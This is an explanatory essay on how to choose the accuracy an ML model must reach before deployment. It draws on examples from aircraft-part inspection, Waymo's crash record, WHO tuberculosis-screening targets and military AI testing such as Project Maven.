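The remaining objection is that a floor in a trivial scenario can block a system that saves lives. For example, a car that recognises obstacles badly inside an automatic car wash, where it moves at walking pace, shouldn't be kept off the road for that reason. A team can avoid this by setting floors only where an error does serious harm. The decision is harder when errors in a scenario could do serious harm but the average is very good, as with Waymo's cars and school buses.

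By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about three fewer per million miles. At two million miles a week, parking the whole fleet until the school-bus fault was fixed would have led to about six more injury crashes a week, if people had driven those miles instead. The benefit is also spread fairly widely. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

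These are the company's own numbers. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the average doesn't cover a country lane in snow. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55. That implies only about three such crashes in the whole record, far too few to divide by scenario. A good average also doesn't rule out a problem around schools. Federal regulators opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica (Claims Journal).

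Still, if the only way to enforce a floor is to park every car, six extra injury crashes a week is a lot of harm to accept. Austin's school district had asked for much less, only that the cars stop driving while students were traveling to and from school. Austin accounts for about 8% of the miles in Waymo's record. If a fifth of the driving there falls within those hours, which is a guess, the restriction would have led to about one extra injury crash every ten weeks. Whether it would have been worthwhile depends on how likely a car is to hit a child getting off a bus, which can't be worked out from the average.

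## How high should the required accuracy be?

In effect, Austin's school district was asking how many extra crashes elsewhere are worth accepting to keep a car from hitting one child. Any required accuracy implies an answer to a question like this, even if nobody asked it. The four main ways to choose the number start from the consequences of each error, how well people do the work now, the total harm society will tolerate, and what the model's answers will be used for.

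Many of the examples come from medicine, where recall is called "sensitivity". Specificity is the share of negative cases that a model correctly classifies as negative. A model with a specificity of 95% gives false alarms on 5% of negative cases.

### From the cost of errors

In a hypothetical example, a depot inspects 1,000 aircraft parts a month, and 20 of them are cracked. A false alarm sends a good part for a needless check, and missing a crack is as bad as 50 false alarms. The inspectors have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, while a model has 90% for both.

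| | Missed cracks | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 4 | 49 | 94.7% | 249 |
| Model | 2 | 98 | 90.0% | 198 |
| Flag nothing | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 1,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 980 | 2.0% | 980 |

The model is a better choice than the inspectors, even though it is less accurate. Flagging nothing is the most accurate option in the table, but also the most expensive.

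The depot can turn this into a requirement by asking for any model that costs less than its inspectors do. With sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, that means

$$50 \times 20\,(1-Se) + 980\,(1-Sp) < 249.$$

A model with 90% sensitivity then needs a specificity above 84.8%, while one with 95% sensitivity needs a specificity above only 79.7%. The requirement is a line of acceptable sensitivity and specificity pairs, so a developer can meet it in more than one way.

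Costs also determine when a model should raise an alarm, by the same rule as for weighted penalties in training. If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a miss costs $C_M$, the depot should flag a part whenever its probability $p$ of being cracked satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M} = \frac{1}{1+50} \approx 2\%.$$

A team can apply this threshold to a finished model and change it later without retraining.

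#### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure that builds the threshold into the score. Net benefit counts the real cases that a model finds and subtracts its false alarms, at an exchange rate set by the threshold $p_t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

At the depot the exchange rate is 1/50. The inspectors' net benefit is $0.016 - 0.049/50 = 0.0150$, and the model's is $0.018 - 0.098/50 = 0.0160$. The difference is equivalent to finding about one more crack per 1,000 parts with no extra false alarms. A model is worth running only if its net benefit is higher than that of flagging every part (0.0004) and that of flagging none (zero).

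*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses prostate biopsies to show where a threshold might come from. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Other doctors and patients will disagree about the threshold, so researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range, people can choose it without agreeing on a threshold.

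#### Can anyone know the costs?

The method's obvious weakness is that somebody has to supply the ratio. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications, and nobody can measure them. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says the ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

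Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a model's probability without a threshold. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 40% and no one knows whether that is high or low, the model is useless however good it is. Anyone who uses such a model has therefore already chosen a threshold, and with it a ratio. This is a good argument for stating the ratio openly, but it doesn't show that any particular ratio is right.

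A rough range for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often enough. The depot's model beats its inspectors whenever a miss is more than 24.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so managers who can't decide between 40 and 200 times don't need to choose. Measurements can sometimes narrow the range. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% it would prevent heart attacks in 1% of patients, as many as it would harm. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

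The range of thresholds needs reasons as well. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tests thresholds from 5% to 20% because these are above the usual rate of bleeding (0.8% to 3.5%) and below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. The upper limit is a judgement about harm, but the lower one comes from how common bleeding is. A threshold of 5% treats a missed bleed as 19 times worse than an unnecessary precaution. If the precaution is only closer observation, some surgeons might reasonably say 50 times, which would put their threshold below the range.

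The required accuracy also depends on how common the real cases are. If only 5 parts in 1,000 were cracked, the inspectors would cost about 100 and the model about 125, so the depot should keep its inspectors. The two would cost the same at about 10 cracked parts in 1,000.

The threshold works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, as Vickers and colleagues note, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. The Air Force program was overconfident, so its probabilities would have been too high rather than too low. A model with a better ranking score can therefore be worse to use. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two real models of prostate cancer risk, and the one with the better ranking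 score (0.67 against 0.61) gave less reliable probabilities.

The method is well known but unevenly used. The review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that decision curves are still uncommon in machine learning for heart surgery. It adds that in a large comparison that did include them, the gain over an established risk score was modest.

### From present performance

A team that can't agree on costs may find it easier to agree that the model should be at least as accurate as the people who do the work now. The team then has to measure how accurate those people are, and the result depends heavily on the method it uses.

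Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derived requirements for image recognition from tests on about 2,000 people. Their principle was that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They worked in five steps.

1. Choose changes that could cause an accident, such as frost, blur or a change in brightness. They tested eight.
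2. Apply each change to photographs at many strengths, and score how much the visible quality falls, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a complete loss.
3. Show each picture to five people for a fifth of a second, and ask whether it contains a car. Nobody sees two versions of the same photograph.
4. Find the strength at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the original photographs. For frost, this was a score of 0.84.
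5. Require that the model be at least as accurate on pictures changed by up to that amount as it is on the originals.

People tolerated some changes much better than others, with a limit of 0.98 for blur but only 0.48 for colour shifts. These limits apply only to images like those tested. On a set of small, coarse images, for example, the limit for frost fell to 0.61.

None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a model could fail with only a small drop in accuracy. ResNet50, a standard network, was 99.5% accurate on the originals and 99.1% on pictures with added noise. The test is also stricter for models than for people. People's accuracy could drop slightly within the range, as long as the drop wasn't statistically significant, but a model had to show that its accuracy hadn't dropped at all. A model with the same accuracy on both sets of pictures would pass only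 about one time in 20. If the rule had allowed a drop of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed the noise test.

In another way the requirement is too lenient, because it only compares the model's accuracy on changed photographs with its own accuracy on the originals. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that passes despite recognising only one in three original photographs and one in three changed ones. A team would have to add a minimum accuracy on the originals, and the perception tests don't supply one.

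Showing people an image for only a fifth of a second may also be the wrong way to test them. Hu and colleagues limited the time to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver can look at a shape obscured by frost for longer. The participants were online workers, and their task had only two possible answers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, add that researchers' human point of view can bias how they interpret such comparisons.

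#### One group of radiologists, three baselines

Even experts doing their ordinary work don't have a single level of accuracy. *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) compared computer programs with three radiologists in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who sorted chest X-rays into four grades. The radiologists' accuracy depended on which grades counted as a positive result.

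| Counted as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly suggestive" of tuberculosis | 38.9% | 88.9% |
| "Highly suggestive" or "possibly" tuberculosis | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| Any abnormality | about 95% | about 46% |

Qin and colleagues set each program to the radiologists' sensitivity and then compared specificity. This prevents a developer from claiming to match the radiologists by picking whichever row suits the product. At a sensitivity of 88.5%, the program CAD4TB had a specificity of 75.8%, compared with the radiologists' 62.5%. The radiologists saw only the patient's age and sex along with the X-ray, so they may do somewhat better in a clinic.

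#### Is matching people enough?

Matching human accuracy is not enough if people do the job badly. None of the three rows reaches 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the minimum that the World Health Organization (WHO) had set for this use, so a program that exactly matched the radiologists would have missed that minimum too.

Matching an expert can also be too much to ask. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few or no radiologists, and a program slightly worse than a radiologist may be far better than leaving an X-ray unread. The right baseline is whatever would happen without the model, which may not be an expert's best work.

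A model with the same error rate as a person can still make different kinds of errors. A careless driver endangers the people near one car, but Waymo's school-bus fault came from one software release and affected a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. A model may also miss things that any person would notice, and its users will be slow to suspect that it has missed them.

If people will keep working alongside the model, what matters is their combined accuracy. A model that is worse than people can still be worth having, provided it fails on different cases. Suppose the depot flags any part that either the inspectors or the model would flag. If their errors are independent, the depot misses 0.4 cracks and has 142 false alarms a month, at a cost of 162, which is lower than with either alone. If the inspectors also miss every crack that the model misses, the cost is 242, only slightly below the 249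 for the inspectors alone.

### From a safety budget

For systems that can kill, engineers often start with the accident rate that society will accept for the whole system and divide it among the parts. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) writes the goal as

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_c}{K}\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $N_c$ is the number of collisions over a distance $K$ and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerable rate.

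Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated such a budget for German roads. A German ethics commission had concluded that approving automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause. In the last step, they calculated how much test data is needed for perception, the part of the system that recognises what is on the road. The most favourable assumptions in their calculation are as follows.

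| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start from human drivers in 2019 | one death per 250 million km |
| Make the automated car ten times safer | one per 2.5 billion km |
| Let perception cause half of the remaining deaths | one per 5 billion km |
| Show this with 95% confidence | 15 billion km without a fatal failure |
| Check one labelled image for every 10 metres | 1.5 trillion images |

The fourth step multiplies the distance by three because luck could otherwise explain a record without deaths. If perception caused one death per 5 billion kilometres, there would be a 5% chance of driving 15 billion kilometres without one. Labelling the images at the lowest plausible price would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. Waymo's entire record up to June 2026 is 270 million miles, about 3% of the 15 billion kilometres.

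With less favourable assumptions, the number of images rises to 23,000 trillion, about 15,000 times as many. Much of that range comes from judgement. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people will want robots to be 10 to 100 times safer than themselves, and say they have no deeper ethical or scientific justification for those figures. Perception's share of the deaths, between a tenth and a half, is also an assumption. Research is needed to find out what risk the public really accepts, because it can't be worked out from the budget.

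#### From crashes to error rates

A fatality rate still has to be converted into an accuracy. If every wrong image led to a death, the perception system could get only one image in 500 billion wrong. The best network that Hu and colleagues tested was wrong on about two ordinary photographs in 1,000. Most errors are harmless, though, because the car ahead is far away or the system sees it in the next frame.

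Somebody therefore has to work out which errors cause crashes, and published safety arguments have often left this out. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier template with two sample claims: the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not show how the detector's accuracy affected the crash rate.

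Their own method starts from dangerous situations, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car. For each situation, engineers identify the sequences of recognition errors that would make the vehicle do something dangerous. In simplified form, the crash rate from recognition errors is

$$\sum_h r_h\, m_h\, c_h,$$

where $r_h$ is how often situation $h$ arises per kilometre, $m_h$ is the chance that the component makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it, and $c_h$ is the chance that a crash follows. Engineers can then divide $m_h$ among the conditions that affect recognition, so that a detector gets separate limits for, say, glare and clear daylight.

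Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets the left-turn situation once every 100 km, that half of the dangerous errors lead to a crash, and that the budget allows one such crash per billion kilometres. The detector may then make the dangerous error in

$$m = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.01 \times 0.5} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

of these turns, or one in five million. If the car turns wrongly only after the detector has missed the oncoming car in three frames in a row, and the misses are independent, the detector may miss it in 0.58% of frames. An accuracy of 99.4% would be enough, and a team could test that in a week. But if whatever hides the car in one frame also hides it in the next two, the detector may miss it in only 0.00002% of frames.

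The required accuracy depends mainly on whether errors occur close together in time. They usually do, because the conditions that cause them, such as a low sun, last longer than a tenth of a second.

#### Why a second system helps less than it should

The same problem limits redundancy, the usual way of making a strict budget achievable. If two recognition systems fail independently and an accident happens only if both fail, each can have a much higher failure rate. In the German example, instead of 15 billion km of failure-free testing, each system would need about 260,000 km, which a single test fleet could manage.

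Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with networks that recognise letters, small pictures and simple three-dimensional shapes. Even when the networks had different designs and different training data, their errors had a correlation close to 0.6. If each fails with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, both fail together with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p).$$

If failures are rare and have a correlation of 0.6 between the two networks, the probability that both fail is about $0.6p$, where $p$ is the failure probability of each network, so adding the second network prevents only 40% of the failures. A pair that passed the shorter test by assuming independence could fail 40,000 times as often as allowed. Training the networks to make different errors removed the correlation but made each of them less accurate. Giving them views from different simulated sensors worked better, but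 not well enough to shorten the test as much as independence would.

These were small academic tasks, and a real camera and radar may fail more independently than two networks do. But relying on that independence requires measuring it, which takes a lot of data. A budget is still useful for showing which errors matter and where to spend money on testing. Its final figure is only as reliable as its weakest assumption, and it may be impossible to prove that a component meets it.

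### From the purpose

The required accuracy can also depend on how the model's answer will be used. In tuberculosis screening, a chest X-ray helps decide who gets a more reliable but more expensive laboratory test. The X-ray has to find most of the sick people and rule out enough of the healthy ones to save laboratory tests. In 2014, WHO set minimum targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for this kind of initial test.

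Qin and colleagues measured five commercial programs against those targets, using X-rays from 23,954 people who went to three screening centres in Dhaka between 2014 and 2016. None of the programs had been trained on these images. Everyone had taken Xpert, a rapid laboratory test, which found tuberculosis in 15.3% of them. The researchers adjusted each program until it found 90% of those cases. The last column is calculated from their figures.

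| Program | Specificity at 90% sensitivity | Meets the 2014 target | Laboratory tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 74.3% | yes | 64% |
| CAD4TB | 72.9% | yes | 63% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 67.2% | no | 58% |
| InferRead DR | 62.1% | no | 54% |
| JF CXR-1 | 61.1% | no | 53% |

Only two programs passed, but even the weakest would have avoided more than half of the laboratory tests. A health service with no alternative would be wrong to reject that program just because it fell below 70%.

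The two passing results are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each program's cut-off using the same patients on whom they scored it, whereas a clinic has to choose one in advance. The cut-offs ranged from 0.34 for InferRead DR to 0.93 for JF CXR-1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one program's cut-off can't be applied to another. All five programs did worse on people over 60 and on people who had had tuberculosis before, probably because old scars look like active disease. The laboratory test misses some cases, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

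#### The targets since 2025

In August 2025, WHO replaced these targets with its *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which covers screening in whole communities, where most people are healthy, as well as in clinics. It sets minimum and ideal targets for each of three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Ideal sensitivity and specificity |
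|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| Used with a second screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| Cheap and simple, for places that other tests don't reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

The figures come from a model of the whole process, including the laboratory test at the end. WHO wanted the process to find at least 60% of people with tuberculosis, and wanted at least 5% of the people sent for a laboratory test to have the disease. It chose 5% because researchers have evaluated the laboratory tests in groups where the disease is about that common. The 60% is a policy choice. An expert group and a public consultation then settled the final figures.

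The minimum applies to populations in which 1% have tuberculosis. Of 1,000 such people, 10 are sick. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity sends 9 of them to the laboratory, along with 198 healthy people, so 4.3% of those referred have the disease. That is a little under the goal, but WHO calls its criteria "indicative rather than absolute". The old minimum specificity of 70% would send 297 healthy people, and only 2.9% of those referred would be sick. In Dhaka, where 15.3% had the disease, 35% of those referred would be sick at that specificity. A test that works well in a busy clinic can therefore overload a laboratory when it is used to screen villages.

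The third kind of test shows how much the required accuracy can depend on the test's purpose. It may miss four sick people in ten, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. WHO accepts this because the test would be for people whom nobody currently screens. WHO also lowered its goal from finding 60% of cases to finding 50% to allow for the minimum version of the test.

#### Do current programs meet the targets?

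The latest large comparison suggests that the best programs have barely improved relative to the old target. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven programs on 3,901 adults in seven countries. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and INSIGHT CXR also reached 70%. Results varied between countries and groups. Choosing a separate cut-off for each population reduced the variation, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had previously had tuberculosis.

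The best score is 6.5 points below the new minimum for a test used alone, though well above the minimum for one used with a second test. The comparison doesn't quite show whether a program meets either minimum, because everyone in it had been coughing for at least two weeks, and WHO now says that people with symptoms should go straight to a laboratory test. Villagers without symptoms have fewer other lung diseases that could cause a program to give a wrong result, but any tuberculosis they have may be at an earlier stage and harder to see. Researchers would have to test programs in villages to find out which effect is larger.

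Results close to the target need careful interpretation. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review, counts an older version of CAD4TB as meeting the 2014 target in Karachi, although its specificity of 69% was slightly too low. Its sensitivity was 93%, so a stricter cut-off might have met both requirements. In Lesotho and South Africa, where nearly half of the patients had HIV, a later version reached 68.2% specificity at 90% sensitivity. The margin of error for specificity ran from 65.4% to 71.0%, so the study doesn't show whether this version met the target.

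A fixed pair of figures also leaves out the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, which should depend on how serious each kind of error is. In Dhaka, qXR could run at 90% sensitivity and 74.3% specificity, or at 92.6% and 70%. For every 1,000 people there, the more sensitive setting finds four more cases and uses 36 more laboratory tests on healthy people, or about nine tests per extra case. In a community where 1% are sick, it would take more than 160 tests per extra case if the program performed the same way. A health service willing to run 50 tests to find one more case should choose the more sensitive setting in the clinic and the less sensitive one in the community. WHO has to publish one minimum, because developers need a target before they know where their product will be used, but each health service can choose its own setting.

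## Who should set the required accuracy, and how well do experts set it?

When a health service chooses its own setting for a program that detects tuberculosis, someone has to decide how many laboratory tests are worth doing to find one more case. A doctor, a laboratory manager and a patient may well disagree, and the company that sells the program would benefit from a lenient answer. Operational experts, who do or command the work the model will serve, are the usual candidates to decide. They often know things a test score can't show, but the accuracy they ask for needs checking too.

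### What operational experts know

Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for CSIS, argues that soldiers should have a large role in judging military AI. One of her examples is a program that recognises Russian tanks from features such as their appearance, heat and metal content. It might be very accurate but would be dangerous in an operation where a friendly army also drives Russian tanks.

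The program in this example recognizes Russian tanks without error, but it wrongly treats them all as enemy tanks. Engineers could test it on a million more images without noticing this mistake, but anyone who had trained with the friendly army would see it at once.

In another of her examples, engineers train a program to find Russian units in a forest, using pictures from past exercises. The exercises took place in winter, when the trees were bare, but the invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are better camouflaged. An officer who had watched the exercises could have warned the engineers about both differences.

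Soldiers also know which errors matter most. Kuntz points out that a program searching video for possible roadside bombs does not need to be as accurate as one that aims weapons, because analysts have time to check what it finds.

Experts are also useful outside combat. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes a program that estimates what a weather radar would show in places without one. Engineers had to retrain the program for different parts of the world. Weather-forecasting specialists worked on it with machine-learning experts from the first idea until after it entered service.

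The argument rests on cases like these and on interviews. A stronger test would have operational experts and engineers each set requirements for the same system, then compare how well the two sets served the users.

### Letting commanders adjust the confidence level

Kuntz proposes that the confidence required of a targeting program should be "dialable", so that commanders can demand more certainty in some places than in others. Suppose a program is identifying targets on an isolated military base when pupils from a civilian school visit. The commander on the scene could raise the confidence the program needs before it calls something a target. The program's description would state the standard level and when a commander may change it.

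In effect, the commander would be setting the confidence threshold from the depot example on the spot. If striking the wrong thing is 9 times as bad as missing a target, the threshold should be 90%. If the children's arrival makes a wrong strike 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 99%.

The dial works only if the program's confidence is roughly right. The Air Force's target-recognition program was so overconfident that it would have met the required confidence at many settings. A higher setting also means more missed targets, so the commander needs to know how many. No setting would protect the friendly tanks, because the program could correctly identify one of them as a Russian tank with 99.9% confidence.

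Commanders may also misjudge when to trust the program. Kuntz describes an experiment in which most people followed a robot into smoky hallways during a fire alarm, although they could see clearly marked exits. She also cites research on judges who accepted low risk scores for white defendants but overrode similar scores for black ones. Fear and the desire for revenge can distort decisions further during a battle.

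One safeguard would be to let commanders on the scene raise the required accuracy freely but make them get approval to lower it. Kuntz already proposes requiring the secretary of defense to approve sensitive uses of AI in the rules of engagement before an operation.

### Retraining and review by the units themselves

Kuntz suggests that when conditions change quickly, a unit should ideally be able to collect new data and retrain a program itself. The National Academies reach a similar conclusion because units abroad may not have a fast enough connection to send their data home. Those units will probably need people and computers that can retrain and retest models on site.

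Retesting is essential because careless retraining can make a model worse, as it did with the wildlife cameras. For systems that can kill or that a mission depends on, the National Academies want an operational test, possibly in a simulator to save time, before any substantial update goes into use. A unit that plans to retrain overnight would therefore need a test method and some labelled data kept out of training before it leaves home.

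Kuntz also wants units to review a program's assumptions before each mission as part of their regular duties, instead of leaving all review to outside testers. Soldiers who depend on a program have a strong reason to look for its faults, but they may also be in a hurry. In a case from 2019 to 2020, Project Maven's testers found that a new version of a vision model performed worse than the one in use. Users needed the update immediately, and the team had to decide whether to trust its own tests.

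The team held back the update and then learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, whose replacements had not tested the new version enough. This is good evidence for keeping outside testers, though it comes from a friendly source, since one member of the National Academies committee was Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had overseen Maven in its first year.

### Users who have never written a requirement

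Soldiers can't always turn what they know into a required accuracy. Maven's users had never worked with AI and were unfamiliar with setting requirements for it or interpreting its test results. Maven's staff translated the measures into terms relevant to the users. A recall of 80%, for instance, means the program misses one lorry in five.

Nobody had set formal accuracy requirements for Maven's models. Instead, the team and the users agreed when a model was doing well enough in operational conditions, compared with how the work went without AI. This was quick, but it left no figure for checking the decision later. Some users may not have agreed, since Kraus reports that the first special operators to receive the software disconnected it.

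The National Academies accept some of this looseness. If a requirement is too narrow, the military may discard a system that did better than expected in tests but missed one specified figure. If it is too broad, the contract may not match what users need. The National Academies recommend constant discussion between developers, testers and users. The amount of testing needed then depends partly on how much risk users will accept once testers have told them plainly about the system's limits and likely failures.

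CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs* also says it is unrealistic to expect the first requirements to capture everything. It describes two volunteer engineers in Ukraine who built a program for finding camouflaged targets in weeks by working directly with soldiers and improving it based on their feedback. CNAS (2025), another Washington research institute, adds that technical scores may not correlate with performance in operations, so teams should expect to revise their measures.

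The timing matters when users revise the minimum accuracy they require. Users who raise it from 80% to 90% after a winter exercise have probably learned something about their work. But if the model has just scored 82%, users need a reason other than that score for lowering the minimum from 90% to 80%.

### The Pentagon's testing rules

In 2023 the National Academies found that the Department of Defense (DoD) had no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, fills part of that gap. It tells developers to repeat training until a model reaches the performance defined in the requirements process, and tells testers to choose measures that suit the mission.

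The manual does not set an accuracy figure or explain how to choose one. It requires the team that helps determine the measures to include experts in AI and data, but not soldiers. Soldiers are involved later, when testers must check whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it leaves its expected range and react in time. Those checks would catch some of the failures that worry Kuntz, but only after the accuracy requirement has been written.

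The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Kuntz had advised against using generative AI in targeting because it makes random errors. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, a generative model made by Anthropic, through the Maven system during Operation Epic Fury. The manual's procedures, as issued in 2024, would not apply to such a model.

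### Ways of collecting expert judgements

In *Help Wanted*, a later CSIS article, Kuntz calls for structured tools, such as dashboards or decision trees, to draw out and reconcile what soldiers and AI experts know before a program goes into use. Other fields have used structured methods for decades.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, experts answer the same questions separately. An organiser then shows everyone the answers and reasons without names, which makes it easier to disagree with someone of higher rank. The experts then answer again, and they may repeat this process several times.

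In structured expert elicitation, a broader family of methods, experts usually give a range instead of a single figure. In a version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, they also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. If the ranges are supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time, a well-calibrated expert would miss on four or more of ten questions only about 1% of the time, so someone who does is probably overconfident.

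Test questions can check how well experts judge facts, such as how often a stretch of coast has fog, but not whether missing a cracked aircraft part is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The organiser therefore has to combine judgements of harm without knowing whose are best, and the result can depend on the method. For example, four maintenance officers at the depot might say that a miss is 10, 20, 50 and 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The mean of their answers is 120 and the median is 35.

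| Way of combining the answers | Combined ratio | Flag a part if its chance of being cracked is above |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 120 | 0.8% |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the four ratios multiplied together) | 45 | 2.2% |
| Median | 35 | 2.8% |

The depot's model was a better choice than its inspectors whenever the ratio was above 24.5. All three averages are above that threshold, but two of the four officers gave ratios below it. Before averaging the ratios, the organiser should ask the fourth officer why they chose 400. If that officer was thinking of a part whose failure would bring down an aircraft, the depot needs a separate requirement for such parts.

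Users can also judge levels of accuracy directly. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) introduces a survey in which people read a description of an application and its error rates, then say how acceptable they would find it. Researchers can use the answers to estimate how much weight people give to precision and recall in that application.

For example, a burglar alarm with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall. People will prefer the first if false alarms bother them more than missed burglaries, and the second otherwise. Engineers can use a survey of this kind to decide which alarm to build, but it records what people expect to tolerate, and they may feel differently after repeated false alarms.

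### How reliable are the judgements?

Delphi has a fairly good record on questions that have a right answer. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments and found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary meetings or a simple average of separate answers. That is some reason to use Delphi to estimate how often a scenario occurs, but less reason to use it to judge harm, where a group can converge because people give way to the majority.

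Cooke's weighting also seems to help. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested it on questions that had not been used to set the weights, and it generally did better than weighting all experts equally. It helps largely because experts differ so much in calibration. Many give ranges that are far too narrow, even on subjects they know well.

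Wording affects experts as well as the public. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Respondents chose surgery more often when given the chance of surviving than when given the equivalent chance of dying. A panel that accepts "finds 95% of cracks" might therefore reject "misses one crack in 20". Asking both ways takes little effort, and an expert who gives two different answers can then reconsider.

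Experience can also mislead experts, as in another of Kuntz's examples. Soldiers who have searched villages for guerrillas label photographs of everyday objects as suspect or harmless, and engineers train a program on the labels. The army had sent these soldiers to the worst villages first, so they label many objects as suspect. A tired or inexperienced unit then uses the program in a village with few guerrillas, where its false alarms could lead to deaths during a tense search.

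Suppose the program flags 90% of the dangerous objects and 10% of the harmless ones. In a village where half the objects are dangerous, 90% of its flags are right, but in one where only 5% are dangerous, 32% are right. Soldiers who had served only in the first village could approve a false alarm rate that would be intolerable in the second. A panel should therefore include people who have worked in different places, and the organiser should ask where each member gained their experience.

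#### Stricter standards for machines

People often forgive a person more readily than a machine. In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that people tolerated less risk from self-driving vehicles than from human drivers. This fits Gottschalk and colleagues' assumption that the public will want robots to be much safer than people.

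A stricter standard can be reasonable, because one software fault can affect a whole fleet and passengers can't take over from a car that has no steering wheel. But a stricter standard can also lead to more deaths by delaying the fleet. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a region and an automated fleet would cause 80. If the public refuses the fleet until it would cause only 20, then 20 more people die in each year of waiting than if the fleet had been accepted. A panel that asks more of a machine than of a person should state its reason, because some concerns can be addressed with less delay. For example, releasing new software to a few cars first would reduce the risk of a fleet-wide fault.

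### Developers, regulators and the people at risk

Developers know better than anyone what a model can achieve and what it would take to improve it. A panel needs that information, or it may set a requirement that nobody can meet. But developers also want their model to pass, so Maven's testers checked every vendor's results on data that the vendor had never seen.

Regulators can hold competing companies to the same standard, and they don't lose sales by setting it high. But they are further from the work, and a single national figure may not suit every place, as with tuberculosis screening.

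The people most at risk have a different claim to a say in the required accuracy, which is that they bear the harm when the model is wrong. A pilot shares the danger of a bad landing aid, but an officer who sets the confidence level for a targeting program is usually not among those it might hit by mistake. People at risk also notice things that others miss. A roadside worker on a panel for automatic braking would have been more likely than an engineer to ask whether the system could detect reflective clothing.

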